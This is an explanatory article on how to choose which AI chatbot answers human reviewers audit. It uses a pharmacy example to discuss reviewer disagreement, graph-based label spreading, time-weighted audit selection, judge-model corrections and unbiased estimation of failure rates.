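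The noise term s² describes slips, such as a reviewer misreading a dose. If slips are independent, averaging n verdicts on similar outputs divides the noise variance by n. A mistaken pass on one refund answer therefore has little effect on the field's estimate once reviewers have failed ten of its neighbours.

**Strictness** doesn't average out in this way. If one reviewer is stricter than the correct standard by an amount b, the average of n of that reviewer's verdicts has an expected squared error of

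b² + s²/n,

and b² stays however many neighbours the reviewer reads. In Jafari and colleagues' study, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 for making the model's limits clear. When another psychiatrist gave a response a 4 on that factor, this one gave it a 2 in 96% of cases.

Graph-based audits can make differences between reviewers harder to detect. Giving all the refund answers to one person would save reading time, but the analyst couldn't tell from the field whether the reviewer was strict or the answers were bad. The pharmacy should assign answers to reviewers at random and have several people read some of the same answers. The analyst can then add an offset for each reviewer to the model and estimate it from the shared answers.

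More reviewers also help, but it may take many. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters each item needs for a reliable comparison. On DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items.

Differences in reviewers' strictness aren't always a large problem. In HealthBench, the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

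**Unclear standards** are harder to fix, because careful reviewers can disagree about what should count as a pass. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists and found that each had applied a consistent approach. One gave high marks for limits only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, so the average of their scores represents neither view.

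Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives correct doses but never tells customers to read the leaflet, and half the reviewers think such an answer should fail. As they read more of these answers, the predictions for the whole group will settle near 0.5 and the variances will shrink. This happens because the answers are all alike and the pharmacy hasn't decided whether they are acceptable, but a manager might conclude that half of them are bad. The pharmacy can settle the question by writing a rule, but not by auditing more answers.

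Some outputs seem ambiguous only because information is missing. In HealthBench, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was phrased unclearly, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Showing reviewers the customer's question and age could therefore help, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context and unclear phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

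### Spreading conflicting verdicts

Another option is to predict the share of reviewers who would fail an output, which captures their disagreement. Klees and colleagues do this with *probabilistic label spreading*. They draw an item at random, have one person label it, and spread that label through the graph before drawing again. An item can come up more than once, and its labels may conflict.

For a pass/fail audit, the predicted share of fails at output q is

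p_q = Σ_j K_qj y_j / Σ_j K_qj,

where j runs over the audits, y_j is each verdict, and K_qj is the entry of (I − αS)⁻¹ that connects q to the output in audit j. S and α are the same as in label spreading. If two outputs link only to each other and α is 0.9, a verdict on the neighbour counts 0.9 times as much as a verdict on the output itself. One pass on the output and two fails on its neighbour would give a predicted share of 1.8/2.8, or 64%.

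The sum in the denominator acts as a count of borrowed reviews, much like the counts in Dirichlet Active Learning. Klees and colleagues use this sum to calculate confidence intervals. But if every nearby verdict is a pass, the predicted share of fails is exactly 0, which may be far too confident.

The method is provably *consistent*, meaning that as the pool grows, it can estimate every item's share as accurately as desired even while the number of labels per item falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the shares change smoothly across the feature space. It also assumes that each label is an independent draw from the item's true share, which would not hold if one reviewer were stricter than the others.

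The number of labels sufficient for the guarantee grows in proportion to

n^(1 − 1/(2(d + 1))) × log n,

where n is the size of the pool and d is the number of feature dimensions. The experiments used 20 dimensions, which makes the exponent 1 − 1/42. For 10,000 items, this reduces the number of labels per item by only 20%, and the factor log n then multiplies it by about nine. Leaving aside the unknown constant, the pool would need about 10^99 items before the formula gave less than one label per item. The theorem therefore says almost nothing about an audit of the pharmacy's size, although the method may work much better than its guarantee.

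The experiments are more encouraging, but the gains are small. Klees and colleagues collected one label for every ten images in each dataset. With tuned settings, their method had the lowest error on every dataset except one of street signs. On CIFAR-10-H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 photographs, its root-mean-square error was 0.109. A simpler method that weighted labels by distance, without a graph, had an error of 0.110. CLIP, an image model that used none of the human labels, also had an error of 0.110.

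With several labels per image, using only each image's own labels eventually became more accurate than spreading labels between similar images. At that point, an image's own labels are informative enough, and borrowing from its neighbours adds error wherever they differ from it.

The method draws items at random, so its results don't show how well V-optimality or any other selection rule works when verdicts are noisy. For 1,000 audits of 10,000 answers, it would repeat about 48 by chance, whether or not a second opinion on those answers would help.

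### Choosing audits when labels are noisy

Reviewers' mistakes can remove the advantage of choosing items over picking them at random. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Al Forhad and Shi, 2026) trained neural networks on items that a program had selected as informative. This worked better than random selection when the labels were correct, but worse when a moderate number were wrong. A mistake on an informative item does more damage than a mistake on a typical one because informative items have a larger effect on the model.

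They then used 20% of the labelling budget to have the same error-prone annotator recheck old labels. This improved the results even when the program picked the labels at random, and improved them more when it picked suspicious ones. The benefit of random checks is puzzling, since a new label from the same annotator is as likely to be wrong as the old one. Checking suspicious labels makes more sense, because it replaces labels that are probably wrong with ones that are probably right. Their mathematical argument assumes independent errors, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who would misjudge an answer the same way twice.

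A program can ask for a label on one of an item's neighbours instead of asking about the same item again. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) looks at selection rules that treat one labelled item as representing everything near it. Even if that label is wrong, such a rule counts the whole neighbourhood as covered and picks its next items elsewhere. The paper's method sets aside labels that look wrong and treats their neighbourhoods as unexplored, so it soon picks another item there. This improved several standard rules on image datasets, across different types and rates of label noise.

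One of their tests for a wrong label trains several simple classifiers on different parts of the labelled data and rejects the label if fewer than half of the classifiers agree with it. In an audit with few failures, the test could easily reject a correct "fail" verdict surrounded by passes, as label spreading can overturn one. The pharmacy should use the test to choose answers for a second reading, never to discard verdicts.

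### Mistakes that cluster on the graph

Shafir and colleagues also note that hard items tend to lie close together, which produces clusters of wrong labels. A program that kept returning to such a cluster could waste much of its budget there, so they give these areas lower priority as the estimated error rate rises.

Cluster-Aware Noise Estimation (CANE) tries to measure how reliable the labels are in each part of the graph. Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) developed it in *Where LLM Annotators Fail* for networks of papers and web pages labelled by language models. In the DBLP network, one model labelled 64.7% of the database papers correctly, but its accuracy ranged from 81.0% in one cluster of these papers to 21.6% in another. A single s² for the whole graph would be badly wrong for both clusters.

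CANE estimates these differences without knowing the correct labels:

1. It divides the graph into clusters and has the model label central items in each.
2. For each item in the first 40% of those labels, it finds the share of labelled neighbours that received the same label.
3. It averages these shares for each combination of cluster and class, and uses the result as the model's reliability there.
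4. It then demands more confidence before adding predicted labels in unreliable areas, and more support from neighbours before overturning a label in reliable ones.

CANE beat the strongest earlier method in eight of ten comparisons. Much of this advantage must come from parts of the method other than its reliability estimates, because removing the estimates lowered average accuracy by only about 0.5 percentage points. Most of that loss also occurred when Thapaliya and colleagues replaced the separate estimates for each cluster with one estimate per class.

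The annotators were all language models, and people's mistakes may follow a different pattern. Borgohain and Mariathas used text embeddings to try to predict which HealthBench cases physicians would disagree on, but did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.485). Disagreement isn't the same as error, but this result gives little reason to expect a similarity graph to reveal where human reviewers are unreliable.

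Relying on agreement between neighbours can also lead CANE to the wrong conclusion. If the pharmacy's reviewers all have the same wrong refund deadline in mind, they will pass all 60 answers that give it, and CANE will rate their verdicts as highly reliable. CANE could also overturn a correct fail that no neighbouring verdict supports. The pharmacy's first 160 random audits would contain only about five true failures, far too few to estimate how reliable a fail is in each part of the graph.

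## How should the choice count reviewer time?

The rules described so far treat every audit as equally expensive. In practice, a pharmacist might check a two-line answer about opening hours in one minute and need 12 minutes for an answer about how three medicines interact. The pharmacy's budget is 40 hours, so the program should rank answers by how much uncertainty an audit removes per minute. For V-optimality, the score becomes

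Σ_t c_vt² / (c_vv × m_v),

where m_v is the number of minutes that an audit of output v should take.

In the chain from A to E, where A has passed and E has failed, suppose C takes 12 minutes to audit and B and D take 6 minutes each.

| Audit | Minutes | Variance removed | Removed per minute | Total variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| B or D | 6 | 1.17 | 0.194 | 1.33 |
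| B and D | 12 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.5 |

C is still the best single audit, but it takes 12 minutes. In that time a reviewer could audit both B and D, which would leave half as much variance as auditing C. C would rank first again if it took less than about 7.7 minutes.

Σ-optimality justifies longer audits than V-optimality does. Suppose one audit would settle a whole group of n outputs, each with a variance of 1. Its V-optimality score is n and its Σ-optimality score is n². Doubling the size of the group would therefore justify an audit twice as long under V-optimality and four times as long under Σ-optimality. Spending four times as long makes sense for estimating the number of failures, but less sense for predicting each verdict, because a group twice as large has only twice as many predictions to correct.

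### Guarantees under a time budget

Choosing the output with the most benefit per minute can fail badly when an output would take much of the remaining time. Suppose a reviewer has one hour left. Reading an agent's record would take the whole hour and lower the total variance by 30, or 0.5 per minute. Reading a short answer would take one minute and lower it by 1. The program picks the short answer, and then the record no longer fits. Stanford SNAP's *Outbreak Detection in Networks*, a set of course notes, gives a similar example in which the greedy choice achieves almost none of the possible benefit.

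Ma and colleagues extended their 63% guarantee to unequal costs in 2012, but it doesn't rule out this failure because it compares the greedy set only with sets that take no more time than the greedy set used. The guarantee can also fail if the program skips an output that doesn't fit and continues with shorter ones, as their algorithm does. In the example, the program could spend the other 59 minutes on answers that reveal almost nothing, using as much time as the record needs but removing about a thirtieth of the variance.

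A simple correction is to compare the greedy set with the best single output and keep whichever removes more variance. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) proved that this always achieves at least 42.9% of the best possible reduction, and that no higher figure holds in every case. In the worst cases, two long outputs each need about 46% of the budget. The greedy method selects many short outputs that overlap slightly with the long ones, until neither long one fits in the remaining budget.

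Other versions have different guarantees:

| Procedure | Guaranteed share of the best reduction |
|---|---|
| Benefit per minute alone | None |
| Stop at the first output that doesn't fit, then compare with the best single output | 36% |
| Skip outputs that don't fit, then compare with the best single output | 43% |
| Greedy+Max | 50% |
| Partial enumeration | 63% |

Greedy+Max, from *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max* (2019), takes each partial list the greedy procedure builds and adds the one output that would help most and fits in the remaining reviewer time. It then keeps the best of these lists. Partial enumeration tries many small starting sets and extends each one greedily, which takes much more computing.

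The difference appears in the chain if C takes seven minutes and the budget is 12. C then has the highest score per minute, but choosing it leaves five minutes, which is too few for B or D. Greedy+Max also ends with C alone. Partial enumeration finds the better pair because it also tries starting with B.

These corrections matter little when every output takes a small share of the budget. Baliga and colleagues show that if no output takes more than a fraction δ of the time, choosing by benefit per minute alone achieves at least 1 − e^(−(1 − δ)) of the best reduction. With 40 hours and no answer longer than 12 minutes, this guarantee is 63.0%, compared with 63.2% when all audits take equal time. With one hour and agent records that take 40 minutes each, the guarantee falls to 28%, so the pharmacy would need one of the corrected versions.

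Baliga and colleagues prove that dividing by any power of the minutes other than 1 removes the guarantee, even with the check against the best single output. An analyst who divides by the square root of the minutes to soften the effect of time therefore loses the guarantee. Their results also assume one shared budget, so they don't cover ten reviewers who each have a separate four-hour shift.

### How long people take to review AI outputs

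Recent studies report review times from under a minute to over an hour. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants spent an average of 81 seconds reading a model's response before they evaluated it, while those who had first answered clarifying questions spent 55 seconds. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked model answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlighting the supporting facts cut their average time by nearly 25%, to about 47 seconds.

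Agents' records take much longer to review. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people with software engineering experience marked the errors in 148 records, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. The failed records in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 65,100 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words, and would take more than three hours each to read in full, so a language model marked likely errors first and people checked its suggestions against the record. This saves time, but a reviewer who looks only at the marked passages will miss any error the model missed.

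Expert work is also slow to judge. In *GDPval* (2025), specialists compared work products from their own occupations. A comparison took over an hour on average, and the specialists agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

At these speeds, the pharmacy's 40 hours would cover about 1,800 responses at 81 seconds each, 60 to 80 agent records, or fewer than 40 expert comparisons. A selection rule has many more chances to correct a poor early choice with 1,800 audits than with 40.

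Asking reviewers to compare outputs instead of scoring them can also save time. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed model outputs for 30 legal tasks. Choosing the better of two outputs took them less than half as long as scoring with a detailed rubric. Their choices also matched the intended order of quality much better, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores.

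Comparisons are less useful for predicting passes and fails, however. If a reviewer could give the exact difference between two outputs in the chain, comparing any two of B, C and D would lower the total variance by 0.5, while auditing C lowers it by 1.5. A comparison would therefore remove more variance per minute only if it took less than a third as long as auditing C. It would also show only which of two answers is better, and both could be dangerous.

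### Do informative outputs take longer?

A rule that seems efficient per audit may be less efficient per hour if it picks difficult items. *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning* (Tomanek and Hahn, 2010) cites a 2005 study by Hachey, Alex and Becker in which selected sentences were harder to label on average than random ones. Tomanek and Hahn also noticed that a common selection rule tended to pick long sentences.

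One study tested ways to account for reviewer time on 3,113 newspaper sentences in which people had marked the names of persons, places and organisations, with the marking time recorded for each sentence. Reaching the same accuracy took over 6,060 seconds of human work with random selection and 3,410 seconds with a rule that divided each sentence's score by its marking time. It took 2,806 seconds, 54% less than with random selection, when people marked only the words the program was unsure about.

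Dividing the score by reviewer time led to worse results than random selection when the score was 1 minus the program's confidence in its own labels. That score ranked sentences well, but a sentence that scored twice as high was not twice as useful. Tomanek and Hahn solved this by dividing exp(20 × score) by time instead. Suppose one sentence scores 0.9 and takes ten seconds, while another scores 0.8 and takes five. Dividing the original scores by time favours the second sentence. The corrected formula favours the first, because its benefit is about 7.4 times as large and it takes only twice as long.

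Tomanek and Hahn suspect that the same problem affected Settles, Craven and Friedland's 2008 study of real annotation costs. That study found that dividing by cost often did worse than ignoring it.

Among the rules for choosing outputs on a graph, V-optimality and expected error reduction estimate an amount of error, which can sensibly be divided by the minutes a review takes. Minimum-norm sampling and uncertainty sampling only produce a ranking, so dividing their scores by time has no clear meaning.

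An analyst could instead set a maximum time per output, but the program would then never choose the longest ones. When Tomanek and Hahn excluded sentences that took more than 7.5 seconds, accuracy improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. In an audit, a time limit could exclude a whole type of failure, such as the UK AI Security Institute's 800-message transcripts full of apologies. Dividing by time also ranks such records lower. The pharmacy could reserve some of its hours for long outputs to reduce this risk.

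Tomanek and Hahn used recorded times, which nobody has before an audit. The pharmacy would have to use the times from its first audits to predict later ones, for example from the length and topic of each answer. The rule will tend to pick answers that take longer than predicted, so an audit planned for 40 hours may run over.

Failures may not take longer to read than passes. In *Is That Clear?*, participants spent about as long on responses that broke one of their requirements as on responses that met them all. If failures did take longer, a rule based on time would tend to select them less often.

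The graph-based experiments described so far counted labels, and none measured accuracy per reviewer hour. Ma and colleagues allowed for unequal costs in their 2012 theory but reported no costs or times in their experiment. The savings on newspaper sentences suggest that counting time can help, but they don't show how much a graph would save in an audit of AI outputs.

### Quick or careful audits

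A reviewer can also save time by reading less carefully. In *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic (2013) let a program set a time limit for each annotation, accepting more mistakes to save time. This made learning more efficient in simulations.

Whether a quick or careful audit is better depends on how many unread outputs remain. Suppose a quick audit takes a quarter of the usual time and has a noise variance s² of 1, or an error rate of about 15%, while careful audits are error-free. A quick audit of B takes 1.5 minutes and removes 0.33 of variance per minute, compared with 0.19 for a careful one. If we considered only the next audit, we would therefore choose the quick one.

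In the chain, that is a mistake. The best way to spend 12 minutes on quick audits is to read B and D three times each and C once, which leaves a total variance of 0.82. Careful audits of B and D leave 0.5. But if the pool contained eight separate chains like this one, 12 minutes of quick audits, one in each chain, would remove 4 from the total variance, while two careful audits in different chains would remove only 2.33. Quick audits are most useful early on, when there are many groups that nobody has read.

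If only 3% of the pharmacy's answers are failures, about 85% of the answers that quick reviewers mark as failures will be acceptable, so each marked answer needs a careful six-minute second review. Even with those second reviews, 40 hours would be enough to screen about 950 randomly chosen answers and confirm about 24 failures. The quick reviewers would wrongly pass about four other failures. In the same 40 hours, careful audits alone would cover 400 answers and find about 12 failures.

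This calculation assumes that a second reading corrects the first. If the quick reviewers all skim past the same line about dosage, more quick audits won't help.

### Several reviewers at once

When ten reviewers start at the same time, giving them the ten highest-scoring outputs can waste most of their work, because similar outputs have similar scores and the top ten may be much alike. Miller and Bertozzi warn about this redundancy.

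Suppose a pool has ten separate groups of 20 nearly identical answers. Each answer has a variance of 1.1 in the first group and 1 in the others. The V-optimality scores are then about 22 in the first group and 20 elsewhere, so the ten highest scores all come from the first group. Auditing those ten answers reduces the total variance by about 22, hardly more than auditing one of them, while auditing one answer from each group reduces it by about 202.

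A list planned in advance with V-optimality or Σ-optimality lets reviewers work without waiting for new picks after each verdict. For rules that use the verdicts, Miller and Bertozzi describe a method that temporarily gives each pick its predicted verdict, updates the scores and then makes the next pick. If few answers fail, nearly all of these assumed verdicts will be passes. But with a 3% failure rate, a random batch of ten has a 26% chance of at least one failure, and an early failure could have changed the later picks.

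Waiting for a whole batch to finish also wastes time if audits differ in length. If nine reviewers finish in 6 minutes and the tenth needs 12, the nine lose 54 minutes between them. It is better to give each reviewer a new answer as soon as they finish the last one. The program can choose the new answer using all the verdicts received so far and, for answers still under review, their predicted verdicts.

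A team may also need more working time per item than one experienced person. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), one reviewer screened 1,131 research records at 1.04 minutes each. A team that divided the same task needed 1.44 minutes of working time per record, or 38% more. Every assistant in the team was slower than the single reviewer, so the difference may be due more to the people involved than to dividing the work. The records were research literature, not AI outputs.

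### Reading similar outputs together

Selection rules that spread audits across a graph may force reviewers to switch topics constantly. A pharmacist who has just looked up the refund policy could probably check a second refund answer faster than an answer about vaccines. *CodeTracer* (2026) assigned all the agent records for a task to the same person, partly so that annotators would know the task well and recognise repeated failures. This is a sensible reason to group similar outputs, but the study does not report whether grouping saved time.

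With grouping, the time an audit takes depends on what the reviewer read before it. Suppose every audit in the chain takes six minutes, except that B takes three right after C. Auditing B after C then removes 0.17 of variance per minute instead of 0.08. The budget guarantees no longer apply, because they assume each output takes a fixed time to audit.

The time saved may not be worth it if it makes a reviewer's mistakes more alike. If n verdicts each have noise variance s² and their errors have correlation ρ, the noise variance of their average is

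s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the noise in ten verdicts has a correlation of 0.3, their average has a noise variance of 0.37s², compared with 0.1s² if the noise were independent. The ten verdicts then reduce the noise only as much as 2.7 independent ones would. If grouping cuts the time per audit from six minutes to three, the ten audits take 30 minutes, while 2.7 independent ones at six minutes each would take about 16.

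The pharmacy could test this before deciding how to assign answers. It could give some reviewers groups of similar answers and others a random mix, time both, and have a second person check a sample from each.

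## What if the aim is a failure rate or a list of failures?

The pharmacy may not need a prediction for every answer. A regulator could ask what share of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and a lawyer could ask for every answer that put a customer at risk. The regulator's figure must not depend on which answers the program selected for audit. The lawyer wants as many failures as auditors can find in 40 hours of reading.

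### How chosen audits distort a failure rate

Σ-optimality minimises the field's expected squared error in the total number of failures, which seems to suit the regulator's question. But the field calculates that error from the graph, so the calculation can be wrong if the graph is. Suppose 7,000 of the pharmacy's answers form dense clusters and 2% of them fail, while the other 3,000 deal with unusual questions at the edges of the graph and 10% of them fail. The true failure rate is 4.4%. Σ-optimality favours the centres of clusters, so it could choose all 400 audits from there. Reviewers would find about eight failures, the field would predict the same low rate at the edges, and the pharmacy would report 2%. The survey risk would not reveal the error, because it falls with every audit whatever the verdicts are.

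Running the rule again would pick the same 400 answers. The remedy is to draw the audits at random, with probabilities that the program records. These can be unequal, as long as each verdict counts in inverse proportion to its answer's probability of being drawn.

Suppose the field's predictions divide the pool into 9,000 low-risk answers, each with about a 1% chance of failing, and 1,000 high-risk answers with about a 25% chance. The program draws 270 audits at random from the low-risk group and 130 from the high-risk group, and reviewers find 3 and 33 failures. The raw rate is 36 out of 400, or 9%, which is far too high because reviewers read a larger share of the high-risk answers. But each low-risk audit represents about 33 answers, and each high-risk audit represents only 7.7. The weighted estimate is

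(3 × 33.3 + 33 × 7.7) / 10,000 = 3.5%.

If the predictions are right, the *standard error* of this estimate (the typical size of its random error) is 0.64 percentage points, compared with 0.89 for 400 purely random audits. If the graph is useless and both groups actually fail at the same rate, the standard error rises to 0.99 points, but the estimate is still unbiased. A bad graph therefore makes this estimate slightly less precise, whereas under Σ-optimality it could make the reported rate wrong by half.

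### Using predictions as a correction

The analyst can also put the predictions into the estimate itself and use random audits to measure how wrong they are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for any source of predictions. For a failure rate, the estimate is

average prediction in the pool + average of (verdict − prediction) in the random audits.

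Suppose the predicted chance of failure averages 6% across all 10,000 answers. Staff audit 100 answers at random, and seven fail. The predictions for those 100 averaged 5%, so the observed rate of 7% is 2 points higher than predicted. Adding those 2 points to the 6% average for the pool gives an estimate of 8%. The audits alone would give 7%, but judging by the predictions, the sample was probably slightly safer than the pool.

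*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for any number of audits. If the predictions are 2 points too low on average, the results of the random audits will be 2 points above the predictions on average, and adding this difference corrects the estimate.

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) shows how much this correction can matter. It estimated how much private money US universities received for research, using 121,070 grant descriptions from tax filings. Three language models and a rule-based program labelled every description, and people labelled a sample of 651. Eight sets of predictions built from the machine labels gave totals between $12.5 billion and $15.0 billion. After correction with the human labels, the eight totals were within $0.4 billion of each other.

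Disagreement between readers affected the total more than the choice of predictions did. Using one reader's labels instead of another's changed the total by up to $3.9 billion, 2.7 times the sampling interval. If the pharmacy's reviewers can't agree whether an answer that omits the leaflet should fail, a careful correction will give a precise failure rate, but only by one reviewer's standard.

With a Gaussian field, the analyst has to predict each audited answer without using its own verdict. The basic field's prediction for an audited answer equals its verdict, so the correction, which uses the difference between them, would always be zero. One way to avoid this is to split the whole pool at random into five parts and predict each part from the verdicts in the other four. Koomullil proves that such a method keeps the estimate exactly unbiased if the split doesn't depend on the sample and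 the program decides independently whether to audit each item.

### Judge models as cheap raters

A judge model can supply the predictions instead of a graph. Reporting the failure rate it estimates, without correction, is risky because judges make systematic mistakes. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes judges as overconfident about answers from models in their own family. If the pharmacy's chatbot and its judge come from the same company, the judge may be too lenient.

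The wording of the judge's prompt can also change the measured failure rate. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and varied only the examples in the judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptable answers, measured accuracy on one video-question benchmark rose by 26.8 points. An equal skew towards rejected answers had no such effect, so this bias would make the judge miss real failures rather than report false ones. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers.

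The correction removes all these biases on average, but it can't make a poor judge informative. Suppose 8% of answers fail, and a judge catches 75% of the failures and wrongly marks 2% of the good answers as failures, so it disagrees with reviewers on 3.8% of answers. With 100 random audits, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.0 points, compared with 2.7 for the audits alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 90 more audits.

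If only 3% of answers fail, the same judge disagrees with reviewers on 2.7% of all answers. A judge that passed everything would disagree on 3%, so the correction barely helps. It works better if the analyst multiplies the judge's verdicts by a factor, here about 0.5, in both parts of the formula. That lowers the variance by 39% compared with audits alone. Koomullil tunes a factor of this kind on the sample.

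Another method models the judge's mistakes directly. If a judge catches a share s of failures and wrongly fails a share w of good answers, it will flag a share

s × rate + w × (1 − rate)

of the pool. The analyst can solve this for the rate. If the judge above flags 5% of the pool, the rate is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.75 − 0.02) = 4.1%. The difficulty is estimating s, because 100 random audits at a 3% failure rate contain only three failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts s and w to plausible ranges, which lowers the variance in exchange for a small bias. The improvement was largest when human labels were scarce.

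A correction measured on one chatbot may be wrong for its replacement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are more fragile than a single model's score, because the judge may err differently on each model. To claim that an update lowered the chatbot's failure rate, the pharmacy would need human audits of answers from both versions.

### Where to send the reviewers

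The weighted draw and the correction work together. In Zrnic and Candès (2024), *Active Statistical Inference*, the estimate has the form

(1/N) Σ_i [f_i + (y_i − f_i) × a_i / π_i].

N is the size of the pool, f_i is the prediction for output i, y_i is the verdict a reviewer would give it, and π_i is its chance of being audited. The value a_i is 1 if the program picks output i and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a_i / π_i is 1, so the average of each bracket is y_i, whatever the prediction.

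For a fixed pool, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N²) Σ_i (y_i − f_i)² × (1/π_i − 1).

For a given number of audits, the variance is lowest when each output's chance of selection is proportional to the expected size of its prediction error. If a predicted failure probability f is reliable, that size is √(f(1 − f)), which is 0.10 for the low-risk answers and 0.43 for the high-risk ones. High-risk answers should therefore be about 4.4 times as likely to be audited, which gives the split of 270 and 130 used above.

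The formula is unreliable when the predictions are too confident. A harmonic prediction is exactly 0 wherever every reachable verdict is a pass, so the formula would give those outputs no chance of an audit. Very small chances can also distort the estimate. If an answer with a 0.1% chance of an audit is drawn and fails, it counts as about 1,000 failures and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated rate. Zrnic and Candès mix the chosen probabilities with uniform ones to prevent this. If half of the pharmacy's 400 audits are uniform, every answer has at least a 2% chance, and one failure can add no more than 0.5 points.

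In their tests, choosing items this way needed about 20% to 25% fewer labels than random selection with the same predictions on an opinion survey and protein data, and over 60% fewer on census data. But when they trained the survey model on only ten people's answers, this method could do worse than random selection until they began updating the model with new labels.

The grant descriptions are closer to an audit, because the program had to choose which machine-read texts a person should check. With 100 human labels, Koomullil's two-stage method had a 42% lower error than a method that sampled texts in proportion to their dollar value. Those 100 included the labels collected in the first stage to learn where the machines went wrong. When the predictions were poorly calibrated, choosing by expected error alone did worse than sampling by dollar value. The study reused existing labels and didn't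 count reading time, so it doesn't show how many hours the method would save.

### Tests on language models

Researchers call the same idea *active testing* when they use it to measure a model's performance. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues applied it to language models in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025). A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts where the tested model is likely to be wrong, and the program draws those items more often. Because it draws one item at a time without replacement, the m-th verdict out of M has the weight

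1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the item's chance of being drawn at that step. Under uniform draws, every weight is 1. For the first of the pharmacy's 400 audits, an answer with twice the uniform chance would have a weight of 0.52, and one with half the uniform chance would have a weight of 1.96.

On four text-classification tasks, including detecting hate speech, the typical error in the estimated loss was 32% lower than with random selection. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size.

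The method failed on one set of film reviews because many of the labels were wrong. Berrada and colleagues looked at the 45 reviews where the tested model had most confidently contradicted the label, and found that 75% were mislabelled. Removing such reviews solved the problem. The same could happen in an audit when a reviewer wrongly fails an answer that seemed certain to pass. Such an answer had a small chance of selection, so the mistake would receive a large weight. A second reviewer should confirm these verdicts before they enter the estimate.

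Weighting caused more problems when models wrote full answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two versions of the weighted method did no better than random selection on four benchmarks. The surrogate was often confident where the tested model was not, which produced large weights that dominated the estimate.

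Their alternative resembles the pharmacy's two risk groups:

1. A small model answers each question ten times, and the program measures how much the answers differ in meaning.
2. The program sorts the questions into five groups by that measure.
3. It assigns more labels to groups that are large or where the small model's answers are inconsistent.
4. It draws at random within each group and weights each group's failure rate by its size.

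This needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random selection for the same precision. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 randomly selected ones. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, so an analyst could use clusters of a similarity graph as the groups without trusting the graph. However, the benchmarks all had answers that a program could check, and Liu and colleagues regard open-ended answers as a remaining problem because grading mistakes can hide the gain.

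### Dividing money between judges and people

These methods take the number of human labels as given. *Active evals*, the method that Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also decides how much to spend on each rater. Let r be the cost of a judge's grade divided by the cost of a human audit, V the variance of the human verdicts, and M the mean squared difference between the judge's grades and those verdicts. If people check a random share of what the judge grades, the best share is

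√(r × M / (V − M)).

If M is at least V / (1 + r), the judge isn't worth its cost and people should read everything.

If the judge from the 8% example (M = 0.038, V = 0.074) costs a hundredth as much per answer as a reviewer, people should read about 10% of the answers it grades. With money for 400 audits, the pharmacy should have the judge grade about 3,500 answers and people read 365 of them. The standard error would be 1.07 points, compared with 1.36 if the pharmacy spent everything on people. This calculation assumes an unlimited supply of answers, and the researchers left limited pools for later work.

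When the judge is more reliable on some outputs than others, the best policy makes the chance of a human audit proportional to the judge's expected error on each output. If that error is above a certain level, the policy always sends the output to a person.

The researchers tested the policy by estimating how often GPT-4's replies beat Claude 2.1's in a public collection of comparisons. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the policy needed about 40% of the budget required with the expensive rater alone. That rater was another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the result doesn't measure savings in human time. On a set of answers that people had labelled as correct and supported by a document, choosing which answers to send to people and sending a random share both improved on using human labels alone, but choosing was only slightly better than sending a random share. The judge's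 poor estimates of its own uncertainty limited the policy, which would often have done much better if it had used the judge's true errors.

The 40% figure also depended on settings learned from comparisons of other models. Without such comparisons, the researchers had the expensive rater grade the first 200 items to estimate the settings, and the improvement was smaller. For the pharmacy, 200 audits would use half the budget and, at a 3% failure rate, would find about six failures, too few to learn where the judge misses them.

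### Why a search needs different audits

Finding failures calls for a different choice of audits than estimating the failure rate. The table compares three ways to allocate 400 audits in the pool with 9,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk answers, assuming the predictions are right.

| Audits | Failures found | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 14 | 0.89 points |
| 270 low-risk, 130 high-risk | 35 | 0.64 points |
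| All high-risk | 100 | No unbiased estimate |

Auditing only high-risk answers finds almost three times as many failures as the split that best estimates the failure rate, but it doesn't give the regulator that rate.

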